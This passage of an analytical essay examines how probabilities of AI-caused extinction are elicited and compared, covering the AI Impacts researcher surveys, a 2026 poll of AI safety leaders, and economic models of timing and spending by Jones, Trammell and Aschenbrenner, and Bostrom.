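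Longer delays make the mismatch between the two readings easier to see. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants governments to hold off superintelligence until 2040. On Lifland's 2022 curve, moving AGI from the late 2020s to 2040 lowers the risk from 60% to 50%, a small reduction for twelve years of international effort. Yet Lifland now argues for many years of slowdown because he thinks the risk cannot become very small without it. He may have changed his mind since 2022, but the two positions are compatible. His 50% averages over every reason why AGI might not arrive until the 2040s or 2050s, while the proposal concerns only one, an agreement to wait until researchers know how to build it safely. Neither the poll nor the Metaculus question covered how dangerous AGI would be after such a wait.

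## Surveys of AI researchers: questions with no date and with a hundred-year limit

Lifland and Metaculus gave forecasters an arrival date for AGI to assume and asked how likely a catastrophe would then be. The best-known survey of AI researchers gave most of its respondents no date for either the arrival of advanced AI or the catastrophe. Its median answer, a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, is hard to compare with the earlier estimates, but people still use it. The economist Charles Jones puts the survey's medians into his models, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the same question.

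AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI progress, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon", and papers from 2026 rely on the 2023 edition. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Of roughly 20,000 people, 2,778 took part, or 15%. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so a higher response rate among worried researchers can't explain the result.

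Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random. Every version asked what probability the respondent put on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause named and in whether there was a time limit. The last column of the table comes from the 2025 journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

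| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, on the assumption that advanced AI will exist at some point. The 2,704 people who answered gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5% and a mean of 9%.

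### What coherence requires

A catastrophe that happens within a hundred years also happens at some time, so for any one person

P(catastrophe ever) = P(catastrophe within 100 years) + P(catastrophe after 100 years)

A person's dateless answer can't be lower than their hundred-year answer, and the difference is the risk they expect after a century. AI Impacts relies on this rule to combine the two versions of the question. If a random group of respondents puts the risk at 5% or more within a century, that group must also put it at 5% or more for all time. A dateless answer of 5% or more doesn't imply the same risk within a century, so the dateless answers can't support a claim about this century.

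The means are consistent with the rule and leave 1.8 percentage points for the period after 2123. The medians are equal, which, taken literally, would mean the typical researcher expects no danger after 2123.

The answers break a different rule. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is only one of the ways that could happen. But respondents asked about loss of control gave a mean 3.2 percentage points higher and a median twice as high. Chance would produce a difference in means that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, and the 2022 edition had the same two medians. Some respondents may have read the question as a conditional one, "if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is that to cause extinction?"

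### Did anyone notice the hundred-year limit?

The equal medians are weak evidence that respondents ignored the limit, because a median can miss a small change when people answer in round numbers. Someone whose estimate falls from 5% to 4.6% will write 5% both times. The share answering 10% or more fell from 47% to 41%, and chance would produce a drop that large only once or twice in a hundred surveys. The means differ by 1.8 points, which is weaker evidence of an effect because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

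The low end of the answers may also differ between the two questions. The middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points without the hundred-year limit and 19.9 with it. If the quartiles are round numbers, they are probably 1% and 20% without the limit and 0.1% and 20% with it.

Some respondents probably did adjust for the limit, but a shift of 1.8 points can't establish much in a survey where mentioning loss of control moved the mean by 3.2 points in a direction that makes no sense.

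Rounding could hide a more serious error than a missing half-point. In another study, college graduates gave probabilities of extinction from AI almost a million times lower when they were shown the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that the researchers' median of 5% stands for a tiny number, because someone with 0.0001% in mind would more naturally write 0% or 1%. That seems right for the median, but it doesn't settle what the many researchers who wrote 1% meant.

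How big should the gap between the dateless and hundred-year answers be? That depends on when the researchers expect dangerous AI, and the survey asked about arrival in two ways:

- High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.
- Full automation of labour is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

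A constant yearly chance of arrival fits both pairs of dates almost exactly, at 2.8% a year for high-level machine intelligence and 0.7% for full automation. At those rates, high-level machine intelligence has a 94% chance of arriving within a hundred years of the survey, and full automation has a 53% chance. If the danger is the same for every arrival date and catastrophe follows arrival quickly, the answer to the hundred-year question should be 94% or 53% of the answer to the question with no date, depending on which milestone brings the danger.

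The mean answer with the hundred-year limit (14.4%) is 89% of the mean with no date (16.2%), though sampling error means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 77% to 102%. That is close to the ratio we should see if respondents associate the danger with high-level machine intelligence, but they could also have given these answers if they ignored the limit. Respondents clearly ignored it only if they tie the danger to full automation, because their hundred-year mean should then have been about 8.5%.

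A century is too long a window to test whether researchers take the time limit into account. On the same timeline for high-level machine intelligence, their answer for the next twenty years should be at most 44% of their answer with no date. If they still answered 14% or 16%, they would be ignoring the limit.

### The timeline inside a dateless answer

Two researchers could both answer 5% to the dateless question while holding very different views. One is certain that high-level machine intelligence will arrive by 2040 and puts the risk of catastrophe given arrival at 5%. The other gives it a 10% chance of ever arriving, no earlier than 2150, and puts the risk given arrival at 50%. If the first researcher expects catastrophe to come soon after arrival, their estimate of the risk by 2100 is also 5%, while the second's is zero.

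Each respondent's dateless figure has no deadline and already includes their own probability that advanced AI ever arrives. It is therefore neither an estimate for a fixed period nor one conditional on arrival. It is an upper bound on that person's estimate of the risk by any given date. If weaker AI causes no catastrophes, it is also a lower bound on their estimate of the risk given that advanced AI arrives at some point.

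Public statements have the same problem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% in an interview but gave no time horizon. In the same piece, Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These two figures are not enough to tell which of them is more worried.

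A small change of wording can add a condition to a question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the survey's dateless question with "unimpeded" added in brackets. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. Most of the difference probably comes from who attends such events. But the added word also seems to make the question about the risk if nobody holds AI back, which is closer to Williams's question than to Irving's.

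The forum post *AGI x-risk timelines* objects that a survey of people working on AI risk that sets no date "implicitly incorporates time to AGI". It proposes asking each person for the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and then for the probability of doom if AGI arrives in that year. A fuller version would ask for the risk for every possible arrival year, much as Lifland later did for five periods.

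### One survey, several risks given arrival

AI Impacts asked researchers about arrival, so their risk estimates can be divided by their own estimates of the chance of arrival. The hundred-year question suits this better than the undated one because its deadline allows a matching probability of arrival. Means are also safer to divide than medians, because the median risk and the median chance of arrival may come from different people, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. With randomly assigned groups, the mean risk divided by the mean chance of arrival estimates the average risk given arrival, with more weight on people who think arrival is likely. The next table does this for both thresholds. Grace and colleagues made none of these conversions.

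| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds of arrival by | 2047 | 2116 |
| Arrival within 100 years | 94% | 53% |
| Catastrophe within 100 years, given arrival within 100 years (14.4% ÷ arrival) | 15% | 27% |
| Arrival by 2050 | 54% | 18% |
| Catastrophe by 2050, if it follows arrival at once | 8% | 5% |

Changing the threshold to full automation nearly doubles the risk given arrival and makes the risk by 2050 two fifths lower. This is surprising because full automation does not seem much harder to achieve. Jobs are made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job.

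Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts are 69 years apart, and they also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Before forecasting full automation, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and tried to name one of the last jobs to be automated, which may have brought the obstacles to mind. Some may also have pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about high-level machine intelligence. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This instruction works like the "barring" clause in Samotsvety's forecasts. If there is a 10% chance that such a disruption prevents arrival, the 94% chance of arrival falls to 85% and the risk given arrival rises from 15% to 17%.

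A 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, makes the gap look less strange than it is. It describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a far lower bar than "every task". That definition comes from the 2014 survey in which experts forecast the lag to superintelligence. A reader who trusted the review would conclude that the researchers expect a 69-year wait between an easy threshold and a hard one, and might convert their risk estimates on that basis.

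The 27% is the less reliable of the two quotients because AI could become dangerous long before it can do every job. If a third of the 14.4% comes from catastrophes before full automation, the quotient falls to 18%. Like the 7.9% derived from Carlsmith's estimate, it also leaves out catastrophes after the deadline, so it understates eventual risk.

Forecasts of arrival dates also depend on how the question is asked. People who gave a probability for each of several years put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence arriving within 34 years, while those who gave a year for each of several probabilities put a 50% chance on it arriving within 17. This difference hardly affects the conversion over a century, which gives 17% on the slower timeline and 15% on the faster one. But the chance of arrival by 2050 is 42% on the slower timeline and 67% on the faster one.

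Converting the dateless mean of 16.2% into a risk given arrival requires the probability that AI ever arrives, which the published curves can't supply. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that turning the answers into a timeline takes two steps, fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and that both involve judgement. Grace and colleagues fitted gamma distributions, which always reach 100% in the end and so leave no room for "never". Using those curves would mean dividing 16.2% by 100%, which leaves it unchanged. If the researchers actually give "never" a 10% chance, the risk given arrival is 16.2% divided by 90%, or 18%.

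The survey also asked about the risk given arrival directly, in a question that told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Their mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, but it should be at least as high as the 16.2% from the question with no date, because assuming that the technology will exist shouldn't make catastrophe less likely. If the chance of arrival is 90%, both means can be right only if the risk of AI catastrophe is 81% in futures where high-level machine intelligence never arrives. The question format is a likelier explanation, since people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes leave less for the worst one than people who see only the worst one. Depending on the method, the same researchers' answers put the risk given arrival at 9%, 15% or 27%.

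### AI safety leaders in February 2026

A survey in February 2026 asked people attending a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who allowed the organisers to publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the range was 5% to 95%. The respondents already thought the danger serious enough to work on, so their answers are weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

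The same people gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The median was 2033, and nobody gave a year later than 2045. Forty-eight of them also gave a year for a 25% chance, with a median of 2030.

These answers, unlike the researchers', can be converted into a risk given that AGI arrives by 2100. Everyone gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, so assuming that it arrives by 2100 can at most double anyone's risk by 2100. The actual increase is probably much smaller. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2033 and the yearly chance is constant, it is practically certain to arrive by 2100, and the median risk given arrival is still 25%. However, a forecast with an early median can still allow for a much later arrival. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving after 2195, and Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving after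 2165. If the leaders on average gave AGI an 85% chance of arriving by 2100, their mean risk would rise from 34% to 40%.

The question never mentions AI, a flaw that no timeline can fix. One respondent said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. "Disempowerment" is also unclear. Another respondent put extinction below 10% but gave a significant chance to permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. AI Impacts says it is similarly unsure how much of the researchers' 5% is literal extinction.

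The answers also don't show when before 2100 the catastrophe would come. If AGI arrives in 2033 and brings a constant hazard that adds up to 25% by 2100, the risk by 2050 is 7%. If any catastrophe would instead come immediately after AGI arrives, and AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, the risk by 2050 is about 23%. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance in a group of 59.

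How much more dangerous the leaders think AGI is than the researchers do depends on which of the researchers' thresholds is the right match. The leaders' definition of AGI closely follows the wording for full automation of labour, but requires machines that can do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 instead of all of them. If full automation is the match, the researchers' mean risk given arrival is 27%, not far below the leaders' 34%. The two groups then disagree mainly about timing, with the researchers giving even odds of arrival by 2116 and the leaders by 2033. If high-level machine intelligence is the match, the dates are only fourteen years apart, but the leaders think arrival is more than twice as dangerous as the researchers do.

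## Economic models: a one-off risk or a yearly rate

The researchers' median of 5% has no date, but an economist deciding how much to spend on preventing the catastrophe has to choose one. The economist also has to decide whether the risk comes all at once or builds up year by year. That choice can completely change the recommended spending, even if the probability stays the same.

### Jones: a single risk after ten years

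Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks what share of income people should give up to make it safer. For a period of T years, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of the period, everyone faces a single risk of extinction, δ(x), which falls as spending rises. Survivors face no further risk from AI. The person chooses x to maximise

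u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the benefit of consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts V because it lies T years away. Spending is optimal when another dollar spent on safety is worth as much as another dollar spent on consumption.

In the baseline case, T is ten years and the risk without spending is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The remaining life of an average American is valued at $10 million, the figure that US agencies commonly use. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the optimal spending is 8.3%.

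These shares are large because a life is valued at far more than a year's income. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. Jones places no value on future generations in the baseline. He also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

Jones cites the survey medians of 5% and 10% as evidence that experts take the risk seriously, but uses a ten-year risk of 1% in the model. Whether that is more cautious depends on the timeline, because the survey medians had no end date. If AI is certain to arrive eventually, is equally dangerous whenever it comes, and causes any catastrophe immediately, then the ten-year risk is the undated risk multiplied by the chance that AI arrives within ten years. The surveyed researchers' forecasts imply a 25% chance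 that high-level machine intelligence arrives within ten years of the survey, but only a 7% chance for full automation of labour.

The next table makes this conversion and solves Jones's equation for each result. Neither step is in his paper.

| Chance of arrival within ten years | Ten-year risk from a dateless 5% | Optimal yearly spending | Ten-year risk from a dateless 10% | Optimal yearly spending |
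|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (full automation of labour) | 0.36% | 4.7% of GDP | 0.72% | 12.3% of GDP |
| 25% (high-level machine intelligence) | 1.25% | 18.3% of GDP | 2.5% | 25.6% of GDP |
| 100% | 5% | 32.6% of GDP | 10% | 39.5% of GDP |

So Jones's 1% is close to what the 5% median implies if the dangerous threshold is high-level machine intelligence, but nearly three times too high if the threshold is full automation. A lag between arrival and catastrophe would lower all these risks. Putting 5% straight into the model assumes that AI is certain to arrive within the decade.

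Jones also runs the model millions of times with randomly chosen inputs. When the risk ranges from 0% to 2%, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is zero in a third of the runs. When the range is 0% to 10%, the average rises to 20.7%. The middle of the wider range is 5%, the same as the survey median, but a 5% risk over ten years is much more pessimistic.

The period the 1% covers isn't entirely clear either. Jones calls it a risk over the next two decades in one place and over the next decade or so in another. At a constant hazard, a 1% risk over twenty years is a 0.5% risk over ten, which would lower spending from 15.8% of GDP to 8.3%.

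Changing T in the model does not make this correction, because the total risk stays at 1% whether T is five years or twenty. T determines how many years people can spend money on safety, how heavily they discount the future and how much of their lives will be left. With a longer period, they can spend less each year and still spend more in total. If the 1% instead came from a steady yearly rate, a longer period would also bring more risk. The last column of the next table, which is not from Jones, shows optimal spending in that case.

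| Years until the risk falls due | Optimal yearly spending if the total risk is always 1% | Optimal yearly spending if the risk builds up at 1% per ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP | 4.8% of GDP |
| 10 | 15.8% of GDP | 15.8% of GDP |
| 20 | 10.2% of GDP | 14.5% of GDP |

If the danger turns out to be five years away instead of ten, someone who believes the risk is one-off should spend slightly more each year. Someone who believes the risk recurs every year and will end after five years should cut spending by more than two thirds.

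### Trammell and Aschenbrenner: a hazard that depends on technology

Jones chooses the date of the danger in advance. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the danger depends on how far technology has advanced. If A is the level of technology in year t, the hazard rate is δ(A), and the probability that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe of its own making is

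S∞ = exp(−∫₀^∞ δ(A) dt)

The integral is the cumulative risk, the sum of the hazards in all future years. If technology only ever advances, we can add up the hazard across levels of technology instead of across years:

∫₀^∞ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA, from today's level of technology upwards

Ȧ is the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches level A, so 1/Ȧ is the time the world spends at that level. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level and therefore halves the cumulative risk. The danger may still rise in the short run because the world reaches the more dangerous technologies sooner, though it also leaves them sooner.

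If the hazard never falls far enough for its integral over time to be finite, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary burst of progress changes only its date. Stopping progress altogether does not help in this model, because the hazard would stay fixed at a positive level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

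All this treats the danger as a state risk. For transition risk, which comes from developing a technology (such as through a dangerous experiment), Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where ζ describes how the hazard changes with the speed of development. The cumulative risk at each level of technology is then proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1).

If ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, so faster progress doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, so faster progress raises the total. If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers it. For any positive ζ, stopping for ever is safest, since the remaining experiments would never take place.

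An invented example compares the two kinds of risk. At normal speed, the world faces a hazard of 0.1% a year for twenty years and 1% a year for another twenty, and is safe after that. The other rows show what happens if progress is twice as fast.

| | Catastrophe by year 10 | By year 20 | By year 40, and in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 1.0% | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Double speed, danger from having the technology | 1.0% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
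| Double speed, danger from developing it (ζ = 1) | 2.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% |

Doubling the speed raises the risk by year 20 from 2% to 10% or 20%, but the total falls by nearly half in one case and stays the same in the other. A forecaster who raises an estimate for 2045 because AI is progressing faster than expected may therefore be no more pessimistic than before about how the story ends. (With ζ at 1.5, the total would rise to 26.7%, so that forecaster would have become more pessimistic.)

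In a 2024 paper, Jones considered an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Jones now describes this as a one-time risk, Bostrom describes it as a constant annual risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat it as a fixed risk for each proportional step in technology. The annual risk and the risk per step are easy to confuse because they give the same numbers when growth is constant. They differ only when growth speeds up or slows down, which is when people most want to use the estimate.

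In the abstract of the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Some acceleration may still be unsafe. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, transition risk can make the safest growth rate finite, although any state risk keeps it above zero.

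### Thorstad's objection

Any estimate that puts total existential risk below 100% assumes that the hazard will eventually fall towards zero. Many writers believe that it will, and that humanity is living through a "time of perils", an idea they trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that they have given little argument for this. They think the risk is high because technology has given people new powers of destruction. But future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the hazard will rise.

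The objection is part of Thorstad's larger argument against the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Harris (2023) describes Thorstad's paper in *Summary*. If the danger never passes, surviving this century mostly means facing the same danger in the next one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the time of perils hypothesis has had little defence, and they offer an economic argument for it. In their second model, technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people act to prevent this. A planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share. The hazard rises at first and then falls, like the "Kuznets curve" that some economists have drawn for pollution.

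Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence supports a decline that fast. In their simulation, technology advances by 2% a year. The hazard is 0.1% a year today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines. The probability of survival is about 65%.

That leaves a 35% total risk, of which only about three percentage points fall in the next 25 years (calculated from their inputs). They also calculate that if technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. But the risk over the next ten years would rise too, from 1.1% to 1.3%, a comparison they do not make.

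Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, because it made consumption the source of the danger, whereas the worst risks, from AI and engineered pathogens, come from technology. In the 2024 version the hazard rises with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the criticism.

It answers that criticism, but the hazard still falls only because somebody makes the best possible choices about safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and cite other researchers who think actual policy is far from optimal. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up technology reduces the chance of long-term survival from a positive number to zero. This seems uncomfortably close to what many people fear about AI, that capabilities will advance faster while safety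 research continues at its own pace.

Thorstad's paper leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, for example by putting a single, careful system in charge of managing all other risks. McAleese's model relies on that possibility. Unless the hazard falls for this or some other reason, a figure for "risk given AGI" needs an end date.

### Bostrom: a risk that falls while people wait

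Delay can also make AI safer, if researchers use the time well. In Bostrom's timing model, all the danger from AI comes at launch, and it shrinks the longer people delay. The drawback of waiting is that people go on dying of ordinary causes. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

Before launch, each person has a yearly chance of death m₀ of 1 in 40, which corresponds to forty more years of life on average. A successful launch brings medicine that reduces this to m₁, or 1 in 1,400. The probability that a launch in year t kills everyone is

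P(t) = p₀ × e^(−kt)

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and k is the rate of safety progress. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, k is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. A person's expected remaining years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × [1 − P(t)] ÷ m₁

The first term is the life expected before launch. The second is the chance of living until then and surviving the launch, multiplied by the 1,400 years that would follow. E(t) is highest at

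t* = (1/k) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + k) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this formula gives a negative number. With 10% safety progress a year, the best delay is 8.1 months if the initial risk is 20% and 9.4 years if it is 50%, as Bostrom shows in a table. Putting these delays back into P(t) gives a launch risk of 18.6% in both cases. Below that level, waiting another year costs more expected life through ordinary deaths than it saves by making AI safer.

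Slow safety progress does not necessarily justify a long wait. If the initial risk is 50% and research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best policy is to launch at once, because people would die faster than the technology became safer.

In the linking formula's terms, P(t) is a conditional risk curve, and the lag is zero because the catastrophe happens at launch. The curve describes deliberate delay, so it avoids the problem in Lifland's poll, where a late arrival was also evidence that AGI was hard to build. Someone who accepts the model with an initial risk of 50% and expects the world to follow the best policy could truthfully give three very different numbers: a 50% risk from launching today, zero risk of an AI catastrophe within nine years, and an 18.6% risk within ten years.

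The short waits depend heavily on counting ordinary deaths. Suppose someone cares only about whether humanity survives, and the other dangers total 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. By the break-even rule used earlier for McAleese's curve, the best time to launch is when P(t) has fallen to 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.105), or 0.9%. Starting from a 20% risk, that takes 29 years instead of 8.1 months. Bostrom's paper leaves this point of view for later work and does not include this calculation.

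Bostrom also doubts that safety progress would be steady. Like Amodei, he expects a pause to help most late in development, once researchers have a nearly finished system to test. He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by driving the work into secret military projects.

As Bostrom acknowledges, there may also be no single moment of launch. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, spreads the danger over an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually every mental task. The AI Futures Project's worked example has a 75% chance of catastrophe over such a period at full speed, which is a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. Gan divides this hazard into state hazard, which accumulates with each month, and step hazard, which accumulates with each gain in capability.

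Slowing down adds months of state hazard but does not change the step hazard. If the same advance took 36 months and nobody made any progress on safety, the risk would stay at 75% if all the danger came from the steps. It would rise to 94% if all the danger came from the months, and to 88% if the original hazard was split equally between the two (Gan does not calculate these three figures). A slowdown therefore reduces the risk only if people use the extra time to make the models safer. In one of Gan's scenarios, a developer devotes all its computing power to safety research before resuming development, which lowers the risk from 75% to 8%.

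Gan's paper also examines a proposed legal limit on the risk that a company may run, for example 1% a month. This is effectively a yearly rate, and it is much less strict than it sounds. A company that stayed exactly at the limit would run a 17% risk over 18 months, or 26% if it took the extra year that Gan allows for delay.
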